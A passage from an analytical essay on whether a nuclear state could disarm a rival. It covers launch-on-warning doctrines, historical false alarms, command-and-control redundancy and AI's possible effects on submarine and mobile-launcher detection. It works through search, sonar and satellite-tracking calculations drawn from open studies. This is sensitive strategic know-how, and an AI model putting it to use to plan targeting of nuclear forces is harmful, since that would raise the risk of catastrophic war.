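**Russia** has moved in the other direction. Soviet planners relied less on launch on warning than the Americans did and expected to retaliate after absorbing an attack. In the 1970s they doubted that American missiles were accurate enough to destroy their silos, and they also had mobile launchers. Radar confirmation of an attack would also have come too late. The United States could put radars in Greenland and Britain, but the Soviet Union had no comparable outposts near the American missile fields.

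The nuclear doctrine President Putin announced in 2024 says Russia might use nuclear weapons after receiving "reliable information about a massive launch of air and space attack weapons" that cross its border. Pimpale reads this as an official launch-on-warning policy, though he is unsure whether Russia would follow it in practice. The wording he quotes allows a launch but doesn't commit Russia to one. Read literally, it would also leave Russia very little time to respond to ballistic missiles, because they would have to cross the border first.

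Russia's sensors have improved since Podvig argued with Lieber and Press about gaps in the radar network. Pimpale reports that new radars recently completed the network's coverage, which the Soviet Union never achieved. Six of a planned ten early-warning satellites are in orbit, although their condition is disputed. Russia still gets less warning from its radars than the United States does, for the same geographical reasons as before.

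**China** was late to develop early warning. Its first early-warning radars came from a failed missile defence programme that ran from 1964 to 1982, when the main worry was the Soviet Union. It now has large modern radars and a group of satellites that are probably for early warning. A Chinese military text that Pimpale quotes says China can launch a retaliatory strike after confirming an enemy launch and before the warheads explode. The Pentagon's newest report on China describes a move towards this posture, under the name "early-warning counterstrike". The Chinese text treats the launch as retaliation, which may be how China reconciles it with its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

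China probably could not launch many missiles on warning of a surprise attack in peacetime, when most of its land-based missiles have no warheads on them.

Pimpale suspects that all three governments would probably wait for at least one explosion before launching a full retaliatory strike. He still thinks an attacker has to defeat launch on warning. These positions are consistent because an attacker that relied on its rival's restraint would be risking its own cities on a guess about what a few frightened people would do in 15 minutes.

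### False alarms

A government that launches on warning could start a nuclear war by mistake. In 1967, a solar flare disrupted American early-warning radars, and leaders briefly mistook the disruption for Soviet jamming. In 1979, a training tape produced a false warning at NORAD, the American and Canadian command responsible for early warning. Hays notes that officials held a first conference to assess the threat but never went on to the next stage, a missile attack conference.

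Pimpale dates the best-known American false alarm to 1980. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told in a phone call in the middle of the night that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a second call that the warning was false. Pimpale says accounts differ on whether the cause was an exercise tape or a faulty computer chip. Hays dates the tape incident to 1979, so if Brzezinski did get the call in 1980, the chip is the more likely cause.

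On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack because a satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off a cloud and registered it as a missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false. He has often been called the "man who saved the world", as *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recalls. Soviet leaders were already so worried about a first strike that they had a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of one.

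Guarding against such errors takes time. On the American timeline, radar confirmation arrives about nine minutes after satellites detect a launch. A government could save some of those minutes by acting on satellite data alone, but it would have no independent check on that data. A government that waits for radar is less likely to start a war by accident, but it is also more vulnerable to a first strike. Moving to a higher alert in response to AI advances would reduce that vulnerability while making accidental war more likely.

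### Why delay is easier than prevention

An attacker may need to gain only a few minutes at one step to keep silo missiles from launching in time. But to prevent all retaliation, it would have to keep valid orders from reaching any surviving weapon by any route, for as long as that weapon could be used.

The American system has many routes. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components, from satellites and radars to telephone lines and radio receivers. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 204 systems, and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours there were more than 150. The totals presumably differ because people draw the boundaries differently. Hays explains that a launch order goes out over several hardened channels at once, including satellite links and very low-frequency radio, which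 reaches submerged submarines.

Pimpale concludes that cutting off silos would be difficult, and perhaps impossible if a country has laid enough spare cables. He thinks an attacker could more easily delay orders to submarines and mobile launchers. For a submarine, though, a late order may be almost as useful as a prompt one.

Some command posts would also be very hard to destroy. Lalwani mentioned bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Aircraft can also serve as command posts, but their safety depends on their alert level. From 1961 to 1990, the United States kept a command aircraft, known as Looking Glass, in the air at all times. Since then, according to The National Interest's *Would America Survive a Nuclear First Strike?*, the aircraft have waited on the ground, ready to leave within 15 minutes of a warning. They now depend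 on early warning, and the article quotes a congressman who worried that an enemy could hit them before take-off. Returning to continuous flights would address this, but would put more demand on aircraft and crews.

Several governments have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an instruction to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Hays says there is no public evidence of similar letters on American submarines. Pimpale says earlier American presidents delegated some of their nuclear authority to military commanders, but the details are secret.

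Russia's counterpart is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which dates from the Cold War and is reportedly still in service. Winter-Levy described it to 80,000 Hours as a system for retaliating automatically if the national leadership had been destroyed. Pimpale says it only gives officers in a bunker the authority to decide whether to launch. His account is better supported because he cites a retired Soviet general, Danilevich, who said planners briefly considered a fully automatic system but thought the risk of accidental war was too great. Under either account, Russia could still launch its missiles after its leaders in Moscow were killed.

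Passing authority to someone else takes time, and no government has disclosed how much. Pimpale's guesses range from five minutes to more than half an hour. He also points out that an attack on the leadership would remove the people able to surrender. An attacker that had just destroyed most of its rival's weapons would want someone left to negotiate with.

Some specialists are less confident in these arrangements. Arceneaux argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (2023) that much of the literature treats a secure second strike as easy to obtain and overlooks weaknesses in command and control. Wright and Fetter find it extremely difficult to imagine an attack destroying a large fraction of American nuclear forces, but they note that there are far fewer key command sites than weapons. Cortino and Murphy describe much of the American system as antiquated and say experts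 frequently question whether its communications would survive an attack. They refer readers to a 2024 study of the subject by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment.

Satellites are a particular concern because the United States relies on a few large ones for early warning. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called them "big, fat, juicy targets". The Pentagon is moving towards larger numbers of smaller satellites. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400 of them.

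Many of these systems also serve conventional forces. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, warned that non-nuclear weapons could increasingly threaten such shared systems and that this raised the risk of an unintended nuclear war. A state fighting a conventional war might damage its rival's nuclear communications, and the rival might mistake the damage for the start of a first strike.

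The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* confirms that the armed forces regularly test the American system, with exercises that include simulated missile launches twice a year. The results are secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the overall chance that an order would get through. The public evidence makes a delay of some minutes believable, but it gives little reason to think that an attacker could block all of a large nuclear power's launch orders.

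### What AI could change

Pimpale thinks AI has its most direct effect on this condition through cyber operations, because they consist almost entirely of software and intelligence work. Command systems contain a lot of old software, which almost certainly has flaws, and people already use AI to find flaws in other software and develop ways to exploit them. Replacing old equipment will not necessarily help. Hays writes that the American move from analogue to digital systems brings speed and resilience but also creates new weaknesses.

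Defenders can also use better tools for finding flaws to repair their own systems. They can examine the real equipment, while an attacker risks discovery each time it looks. Many of these systems are harder to reach because they have no connection to the internet, although Pimpale points out that the Stuxnet virus spread to systems isolated in the same way. If the owner notices an intrusion, it can fix the flaw and may also raise its alert level, leaving the attacker worse off.

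Winter-Levy gave 80,000 Hours three reasons to doubt that an attacker could rely on a cyber operation. Nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected, with duplicate channels running different software. The attacker would probably need to keep its access for a long time, which increases the risk of discovery and of a dangerous reaction. The attacker also could not rehearse on the real network, because a test might look like the start of a first strike, so it would have to practise on a model built from incomplete knowledge of a secret system.

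The third of these is the hardest for AI to overcome. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole American system during a real crisis. If the United States cannot model its own system, a foreign attacker is much less able to. AI might improve the attacker's model, but it could not show that the model matched the real network on the day of the attack. Winter-Levy accepts that a cyber operation might gain time for other parts of an attack, which is consistent with delay being the realistic aim.

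AI could also make command systems harder to disrupt. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) suggested that automation might let damaged networks repair themselves and help orders get through jamming. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) expect new technologies to threaten nuclear forces but also to provide better warning and more robust communications. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so give leaders more time to confer. He reports that the United States has not decided to put AI into the most critical parts of the process, and that Strategic Command has promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use.

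That promise may not be enough. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) reports concern among its scientific advisers that AI could make the information given to human decision-makers less reliable. Shanahan worries about false confidence, because people under extreme pressure tend to trust machines too much, and leaders may not know that AI shaped the intelligence they are reading. A leader who trusts a faulty system could launch in response to an attack that does not exist. If leaders have learned to distrust the system, they might wait for proof during a real attack, and the country could lose its silos in the meantime.

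## Second condition at sea: finding missile submarines

An attacker cannot rely on delaying a missile submarine's orders, because the submarine can retaliate hours late, or under standing orders if it has lost contact with its government. The attacker has to find the submarines and sink them. The number it must find varies by country and over time. Eight to ten American missile submarines are usually at sea, while China sometimes has none out. Navies keep their real detection abilities secret, so the public debate relies on physics, former officials' disclosures about the Cold War, and a few detailed technical studies.

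### From search to destruction

An attacker has to complete five steps against every boat:

1. Search: bring a sensor close enough to have a chance of noticing the boat.
2. Detection: pick the boat's signal out of the background noise.
3. Identification: establish that the signal comes from a missile submarine and not from a ship, an attack submarine or a decoy.
4. Tracking: keep an up-to-date estimate of the boat's position until the attack.
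5. Destruction: hit the boat while that estimate is still good, at nearly the same time as all the others.

The search alone can take months. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, imagines ten American attack submarines (nuclear-powered boats built to hunt ships and other submarines) looking for five missile submarines in a Chinese or Russian bastion. Two search for each missile submarine within a known patrol area of 600,000 square kilometres. They move at 10 kilometres an hour and detect anything within 10 kilometres, with no false alarms and no interference from the defender. Each pair takes 63 days to cover its area once.

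That would be long enough to find a stationary target for certain. A moving one may slip into water the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it follows the standard formula for a random search:

P = 1 − e^(−c)

Here c is the area the hunters have swept divided by the area they have to search. One full sweep (c = 1) gives a 63% chance of finding the boat, and three sweeps give 95%. Stefanick calculates that the ten hunters would have a 77% chance of finding all five boats in 180 days, but about 10% in 60 days.

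An attacker planning a first strike would need to find the boats much sooner. On the same assumptions, to have a 95% chance of finding each boat within three days, it would need 125 attack submarines per boat, or 625 for all five. The United States had 50 attack submarines in 2022. A sensor with a longer range, or a faster vehicle to carry it, would reduce the number needed in proportion.

Sensors sensitive enough to catch a submarine's faint signal also react to random noise, and making them less sensitive to reduce false alarms means missing more submarines. Suppose a navy divides 10 million square kilometres of ocean into 100,000 squares and checks each one every hour. If its sensors wrongly report a submarine in only 0.1% of the empty squares, it gets about 100 false alarms an hour, compared with perhaps ten real submarines.

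A correct detection also goes out of date. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 300 square kilometres after one hour, and about 11,000 after six. To follow it, the searching navy has to link each new contact to the right earlier one. False alarms can be linked into a track for a submarine that does not exist, and Stefanick warns that such false tracks multiply quickly and look the same as real ones.

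The risk of failure compounds across these steps. In the worked example, the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each submarine, and so a 74% chance of destroying all six. If it instead had a 95% chance of success at each of the five steps, its chance of destroying any one submarine would be 77%, and its chance of destroying all six would fall to 21%, assuming that outcomes are independent across steps and submarines.

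### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

The Cold War provides the best evidence that a navy can find its rival's missile submarines. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so the boats had to sail close to the United States. As Pimpale recounts, boats from the main Soviet ports had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy laid underwater microphones across this gap for its Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS). The system used the deep sound channel, a layer of the ocean in which sound can travel for hundreds of miles.

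The chokepoint made the search much easier, because the Americans knew where the boats would pass. The hydrophones gave only a rough position, which aircraft and submarines then had to narrow down. American attack submarines also waited outside Soviet ports and trailed missile submarines on patrol. The American submarines were much quieter than the Soviet boats, whose engine noise made it hard for their crews to hear a pursuer.

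By the 1980s, Soviet missiles could reach the United States from much farther away, so the Soviet navy kept its missile submarines in bastions near home. The water there was too shallow for the deep sound channel. The United States responded with hydrophone arrays towed behind ships and with better intelligence, including taps on Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later said of the Soviet boats that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

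Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that most scholars have underestimated this record. They find that the United States developed substantial intelligence capabilities for tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, and they conclude that retaliatory forces were much less safe than most specialists accept. Their history is a good reason to doubt that a fleet is safe just because nobody has publicly shown how to find it.

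But tracking submarines in peacetime does not show that a navy could destroy them all at once. Even Jeremiah claimed only that the navy could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet fleet at short notice. No war tested whether the navy could have sunk every submarine before any fired.

The American advantage came mainly from having quieter submarines, and it shrank as Soviet and then Russian boats became quieter. In 2021 an American general told Congress that Russia's newest cruise-missile submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones. US naval intelligence had assessed Russia's current class of missile submarine as only slightly louder than those cruise-missile boats. The US fleet of attack submarines, which hunt missile submarines, has also shrunk, from 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 to about half that number.

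Quieting matters because passive sonar, which only listens, shows the direction of a sound but usually not its distance. A trailing submarine must manoeuvre to work out the distance, which means moving faster than its target without being heard. American boats could do this against noisy Soviet ones. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China.

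Pimpale concludes that the United States has probably lost its ability to track both countries' boats. His main evidence is the 2018 congressional testimony of James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, who said that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough to find "with high certainty" once a crisis began. The longer passage that Stefanick quotes supports a narrower conclusion. Fanell was urging the navy to follow every Chinese boat from the moment it left port, because finding it later would be unreliable, so he presumably thought that trailing was still possible.

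### What sonar can detect

Sound remains the most useful signal because it travels efficiently through water. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller without emitting any signal that would reveal the listener. Background noise from waves, shipping and sea life limits its performance, and a more sensitive microphone also picks up more of that noise. Longer arrays of microphones and longer listening times help separate the submarine's sound from the background, but only up to a point, because the ocean distorts sound as it travels.

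Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study that estimated how far away American equipment could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide passage between the East China Sea and the Pacific. The ranges below combine the study's results for two ways of analysing the sound.

| Sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1 to 6 km | 3 to 49 km |
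| Large array on the seabed | 5 to 63 km | 50 to 90 km |

A submarine can therefore avoid much of the danger by slowing down. Detection also depends heavily on local conditions. In the deep central South China Sea, ambient noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. East of Hainan, a small change in direction can change how much sound is lost by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000. In the Barents Sea, one of Russia's bastions, growing ship traffic has recently raised noise by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in power. Stefanick writes that such variations can shorten detection ranges more than decades of quieting have.

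Nuclear submarines can be so hard to hear that they sometimes collide, as the British missile submarine HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant did in the Atlantic in 2009. Warming seas may make them even harder to hear. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) modelled how warming affects underwater sound and found that detection ranges shrank in most of the areas it studied.

Some newer proposals would greatly increase the number of listening points. UK Defence Journal describes distributed acoustic sensing, which measures tiny strains in the optical fibres of undersea cables and could turn a single transoceanic cable into an enormous hydrophone. A passing submarine would then be more likely to come near a listening point, but most of the ocean is far from any cable.

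Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of ship-towed low-frequency systems at roughly 50 to 100 kilometres. That is five to ten times the range in Stefanick's example and would speed up a search accordingly. But a submarine's crew can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the ship can detect the echo, so they know the ship's direction and have time to move away. Hull coatings also absorb some of the sound.

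### Magnetism, radar, lasers and neutrinos

Other sensors are designed to detect a submarine's physical effects instead of its sound. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), an article in *International Security* by Eli Sanchez of MIT, examines the technologies that analysts most often cite as threats to missile submarines. According to an MIT seminar on his research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez made order-of-magnitude estimates for each technology to see whether it would overcome the existing limits on detection and whether the necessary advances were plausible.

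**Magnetic sensors** measure how a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Stefanick gives their range as about one kilometre. The signal falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the range takes eight times the sensitivity. Pimpale reports that China developed a superconducting detector in 2017 that could find a submarine six kilometres away, where the signal is 216 times weaker than at one kilometre. UK Defence Journal suggests that quantum magnetometers could in theory detect a hull tens of kilometres away. At 30 kilometres, the signal would be 27,000 times weaker than at one.

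Even a six-kilometre range would be useful if the detector worked as well from an aircraft. An aircraft flying at 400 kilometres an hour would sweep 4,800 square kilometres an hour, 24 times as much as an attack submarine in Stefanick's example. A hundred such aircraft could cover 10 million square kilometres in less than a day. But a detector's range in a test does not show how often it would raise false alarms over a real ocean, and Stefanick notes that very sensitive detectors would be easy to fool with magnetic decoys. Sanchez concludes that quantum sensors would not help much, because they do not address the current technical limitations. Sensors for gravity and electric fields look even less useful for a wide search.

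**Radar** cannot penetrate far into seawater, but a submarine's wake can change the surface above it. Synthetic aperture radar, often carried on satellites, can image the surface by day or night and through cloud, and might reveal these changes. They are strongest when a submarine is shallow and fast. In a Chinese simulation that Stefanick quotes, the chance of detection "decreases dramatically" for slow or deep objects and in high winds. Ships also leave wakes, and sea ice hides the surface.

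American and Soviet scientists began studying this method in the 1970s. Stefanick sees no evidence that a satellite radar could reliably detect missile submarines moving slowly at depth with few false alarms. Pimpale is more hopeful, especially about shallow bastions, where wakes are easier to see. He expects both the United States and China to be able to build a radar constellation with continuous coverage by 2030, but this coverage would help only if the wakes were visible in the images.

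**Lasers** can detect a submarine directly, because light that bounces off the hull returns sooner than light from deeper water. According to Pimpale, they work down to about 200 metres, and China is developing a system meant to reach 500 metres. Clouds block the light, and they cover the Taiwan Strait 50% to nearly 80% of the time.

Stefanick estimates how much laser power a satellite would need to detect a submarine. The satellite moves at about 7,000 metres a second and might have to hit a submarine 10 metres wide with at least three pulses, which requires about 2,000 pulses a second. If each pulse needs one joule, the laser has to deliver two kilowatts, while laser weapons start at about ten kilowatts. The laser would light up only a narrow line beneath the satellite, so covering a whole ocean would take a great many satellites or much more powerful ones. A defender could also add false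 targets cheaply. Sanchez finds that both laser detection and space-based sensors would require advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future.

**Neutrino detection** is the most speculative option. A submarine's reactor may emit 10^18 neutrinos a second, and no shielding can stop these particles because they pass through almost everything. That also makes them very hard to detect, which is why the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan uses about 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale is somewhat optimistic because a recent experiment detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only three kilograms, and because certain quantum effects might make much smaller detectors possible. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether detectors based on those effects are physically possible.

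This signal, too, weakens with distance. At 100 kilometres, only about 800 of the submarine's neutrinos would cross each square centimetre every second. The Sun sends tens of billions through the same area, although most of those have less energy. A small detector would have to separate the submarine's neutrinos from this background and work out where they came from.

### Underwater drones

Uncrewed underwater vehicles, or underwater drones, could carry sensors into places too dangerous for a crewed submarine. They are cheaper and quicker to build than attack submarines, so a navy could have many more of them. Pimpale thinks AI could give a small drone enough judgement to find and follow a submarine.

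Energy would still limit how long a drone could trail a submarine. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large drone with an advanced hydrogen-and-oxygen power system could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, which would take less than 13 days. At 19 kilometres an hour, it could travel for only about 30 hours and cover 560 kilometres. Missile submarines stay at sea for much longer, so drones would have to trail them in relays. Diesel engines would extend the range, but they are noisy, and a quiet nuclear-powered drone would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

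Drones in a relay must also communicate, but radio does not travel far through seawater, and a loud acoustic signal would reveal the drone. Stefanick assumes that a drone could call a replacement from 10 kilometres away, which he considers a generous assumption. To have one within reach wherever a submarine might go in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, a navy would need about 100,000 drones on station, and more in transit or under repair. The number falls with the square of the communication range, so a quiet link that worked over 30 kilometres would reduce it to about 11,000.

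Real programmes are a long way from this. O'Connor (2026) reports in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* that the US Navy's large Orca drone is about five years behind schedule. In the same article, Bruce Jones of Brookings says "basic problems of physics" limit how far and how fast an operator can communicate with such a vehicle. A smarter drone would need fewer instructions, but it would still have to report where the submarine was.

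### What machine learning adds

Machine learning can help at several steps. A neural network trained on recordings can learn to distinguish a submarine from a fishing boat, across more sensors than a human operator could follow. The US Navy tested such a system, SensorMAX, during a naval exercise near Hawaii in July 2026. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) describes how helicopters dropped floating acoustic sensors called sonobuoys and the software helped their crews identify targets. Lockheed Martin, which makes SensorMAX, says that a crew can monitor up to eight buoys at once, twice as many as before, and that operators can retrain the model on a new sound in under five minutes.

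This makes identification faster and lets each crew cover more water. It does not show that the system can detect quieter submarines or detect them from farther away, and the helicopters still had to drop their buoys in the right area.

Sensor fusion, which combines data from different kinds of sensor, could make a larger difference. In the earlier example, a network with a 0.1% false-alarm rate produced about 100 false alarms an hour. Requiring a second, independent sensor with the same rate to agree would reduce that to about one every ten hours. But if each sensor detected a real submarine only half the time, they would both detect it only a quarter of the time. The calculation also assumes that both sensors cover the same water at the same moment and that no decoy can fool both.

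More sophisticated methods combine the sensors' raw data before deciding whether a submarine is there. This can recover weaker signals, but the network has to carry far more data over links between sensors, which a defender can jam or cut.

Background noise ultimately limits what any algorithm can detect. If a submarine's sound is much weaker than the random variation in the background, recordings with and without the submarine are almost the same, and a better algorithm can use only the small difference between them. Published neural networks still perform worse as the signal weakens. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power once false alarms become dense enough.

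His paper went through security review in February 2024, so its account of AI is dated. Later systems may extract much more information from the same recordings than those he considered. They could also help researchers design better sensors and run more simulations, and Pimpale expects a large part of the gain to come from such research. But the physical limits on sound, light and magnetic fields would still apply.

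AI can help the defender as well. A country can continuously record the background noise in its own bastion and knows where its boats are, so it has better data for training a model to recognise intruders. It could also use AI to generate convincing false signals. Stefanick expects only a modest gain from this, because playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater speaker is already fairly simple.

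### Open ocean and bastions

American missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, mostly without escorts, so their safety depends on not being found. Stefanick writes that the patrol areas are about ten times as large as the Chinese or Russian bastions and would take about ten times as long to search. An attacker would need sensors that could cover whole oceans, which is why Pimpale thinks China would have to invest heavily in satellites. But if an attacker did find an American boat, few friendly forces would be nearby to keep the boat from being trailed.

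Russia's bastions in the Barents, Kara and Okhotsk seas cover roughly 3 million square kilometres in total. China's likely patrol areas in the South China, East China and Yellow seas and the Bohai Gulf are about the same size. An American attacker would know roughly where to look, but would have to search within reach of enemy aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors.

A long search favours the defender in a bastion, because the defender can find the attack submarine while it searches. If the defender's sensors encounter the attack submarine at rate d, and the attack submarine encounters the missile submarine at rate h, the chance that the defender finds the attack submarine first is d/(d + h). When d is three times h, that chance is 75%. The defender can raise d by adding sensors, and can use active sonar freely because it has little need to hide. Several silent receivers can listen for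 echoes from one loud transmitter, so an intruder that hears the transmitter still doesn't know where the receivers are.

Trailing carries a similar risk. A missile submarine can lead any pursuer through an area full of its own side's sensors, a tactic Cold War analysts called delousing. Stefanick expects these defences to make it hard to keep trailing a submarine even after finding it, because the pursuer would have to keep avoiding sonar and other threats.

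Decoys waste the hunter's time. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone, Surrogat, that it says can imitate a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres, but outsiders do not know whether it works as advertised. Shallow water would help such a decoy at long range, because it removes the high frequencies that might otherwise distinguish a recording from a real submarine.

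Both countries are also installing seabed sensors. Russia has been building a network called Harmony in the Arctic, and in 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi, about $300 million, on underwater surveillance in the South and East China seas. Horowitz (2026) discussed China's underwater drones and its "Transparent Oceans" programme in testimony to a US congressional commission, but warned that public information was limited and his conclusions were tentative. A network built to protect a bastion would not necessarily be able to find American submarines thousands of kilometres away.

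Ships, aircraft and attack submarines that protect missile submarines in a bastion are not available for other tasks. Submarines that leave a bastion must also pass through straits that the United States and its allies watch. Hunting missile submarines also takes forces away from other tasks, and the United States would want its attack submarines for many other purposes in a war over Taiwan. Stefanick therefore thinks that the safety of Chinese missile submarines would depend partly on how many attack submarines Washington was willing to commit to the hunt, and how early.

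### Why the main assessments disagree

| | Pimpale | Stefanick | Sanchez |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | A state with a large enough AI lead could build a useful surveillance system in 2 to 4 years | New technology will protect missile submarines more than it threatens them | Only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually |
| Period | A scenario set in the mid-2030s | The next 20 years and beyond | The coming decades |
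| View of progress | One side develops sensors faster than its rival can respond | Both sides improve in parallel | Published results suggest evolutionary, not revolutionary, gains from AI |

Pimpale agrees with the others that no single sensor would be enough, but he expects a combination of better sonar, wake and magnetic sensors, satellites and drones to work. He estimates that a new submarine would take five to seven years to build even with advanced AI, while satellites might take only one or two. The attacker's sensors could then be ahead of the rival's submarines for a few years.

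Stefanick's forecast is vulnerable to this argument because it assumes that the United States, China and Russia will improve their sensors and signal processing at roughly the same pace. A country with a large AI lead could improve them much faster than the others. The unclassified results that Sanchez relies on are also a less certain guide to the coming decades than to the next few years.

But the 2-to-4-year estimate mainly concerns how quickly a state could build the system. Pimpale gives no calculation to show that the system would find slow, deep submarines. The satellites that take up most of his schedule would carry the radar and lasers that Stefanick and Sanchez find least convincing against such boats. A defender could also respond with the submarines it already has, by slowing them down, taking them deeper or deploying decoys.

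People have been predicting transparent oceans since at least 2015. That year, Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015) reported a forecast by Bryan Clark, a former submariner, that new sensors and computing power were making submarines much easier to detect. In 2020, a panel at the Australian National University judged that the oceans were likely to become transparent by the 2050s in most circumstances, according to a later addition to the blog post *Quantum sensors and vulnerable submarines* (2017). Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (September 2026) still described the seas as "far from transparent".

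Sanchez and Stefanick have the stronger case on whether a state could find every American submarine on patrol. No published test has shown that a sensor can search an ocean for slow, deep boats, and an attacker that missed one would face about 90 warheads. Pimpale suggests finding most of the boats and using missile defence to intercept missiles from the rest. This is more plausible against China, whose boats carry far fewer warheads and are sometimes all in port.

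## Second condition on land: finding mobile launchers

On any clear day, a satellite can photograph a mobile launcher on the road but not a submerged submarine. Pimpale therefore thinks launchers are a fundamentally easier target. He calls finding them the most technically achievable part of a disarming strike, though elsewhere he says the same of degrading launch on warning. But an attacker has to know where nearly all the launchers are at one moment, deep inside the rival's territory, while the rival chooses when each one moves.

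### Which attackers face this problem

The United States and its allies Britain and France have no mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, so a Chinese strike on the United States could skip this part of the second condition. An American attacker would have to find 198 such launchers in Russia, or 132 in China along with its shorter-range DF-26s. Pimpale writes that only Russia and China field mobile intercontinental missiles, but the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, a research plan on tracking such weapons, also lists North Korea among the states that protect their arsenals with mobile missiles.

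An attacker needs to search only for launchers that have left their garrisons, and most leave only in a crisis. Even in peacetime, though, many could be in the field. The highest peacetime share Podvig considered for Russia was a quarter of its launchers. At that share, about 50 would be out of garrison during a surprise attack, and at a tenth, about 20 would be.

### How the search area grows

As with a submarine, every sighting goes out of date. If a launcher can drive in any direction, the area to be searched is

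A = π(v·t)²

where v is the launcher's speed and t is the time since the last sighting. Because the area depends on the square of the time, a short delay costs the attacker little and a long one costs a great deal. The table uses an invented launcher that averages 30 kilometres an hour.

| Time since last sighting | Farthest the launcher can be | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 km | about 3 sq km |
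| 12 minutes | 6 km | about 113 sq km |
| 30 minutes | 15 km | about 707 sq km |
| 2 hours | 60 km | about 11,300 sq km |

Cutting the time between observations from 30 minutes to two makes the area where a launcher might be 225 times smaller, because the area grows with the square of the time. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that in most unclassified models the attacker bombards this whole area, so its size determines how many warheads the attacker needs. The defender can enlarge the area by using faster launchers. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area, and Winter-Levy pointed out that building faster trucks takes no advanced technology.

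The formula exaggerates the area, because heavy launchers mostly keep to roads. On a single mountain road with no turnings, a launcher could be anywhere on a 30-kilometre stretch after half an hour and anywhere on a two-kilometre stretch after two minutes, which is only a 15-fold difference. Most road networks fall between the two cases.

The launcher also keeps moving after the last observation. If a weapon takes ten minutes to arrive and cannot change its aim in flight, a two-minute gap between observations becomes a 12-minute gap by the time it lands. The launcher could then be anywhere within 113 square kilometres, 36 times the area it could reach in two minutes. Better satellites cannot shorten the weapon's flight time.

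### Moving in the gaps

Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a launcher's crew can know when one will pass, park under cover while it is overhead, and drive once it has gone. According to the Stanton Foundation proposal, a gap of tens of minutes lets a launcher move tens of kilometres without risk of detection. After the first such move, the attacker no longer knows where the launcher is. After four half-hour gaps, a hypothetical launcher driving at 30 kilometres per hour could be 60 kilometres away, and the attacker would have 16 times as much ground to search as after the first gap.

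The proposal therefore treats tracking as a contest over the attacker's beliefs about where each launcher is. For each launcher, the attacker has a map of how likely it is to be in each place. A sighting narrows the map, and so does a clear view of an empty road, because it rules out one route the launcher might have taken. The map spreads out again whenever the launcher goes unobserved, and the defender moves the launcher only when doing so will spread the map further. An attacker cannot expect to see every launcher when it decides to strike, so it has to keep these maps up to date for the whole force for days or weeks beforehand, in all weather.

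Shorter gaps make hiding more expensive because it requires more shelters. With 30-minute gaps, the invented launcher needs a shelter every 15 kilometres along a 300-kilometre route, or about 20 in all. With two-minute gaps, it needs one every kilometre, or about 300. Pimpale concludes that hiding from passing satellites becomes impractical once coverage is dense enough. A defender that could no longer rely on the gaps would have to cover the roads themselves.

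### MacDonald's model of radar tracking

Optical satellites need daylight and clear skies, so watching a whole country at all hours takes radar. In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald studied how many radar satellites an attacker would need and whether the defender could defeat them.

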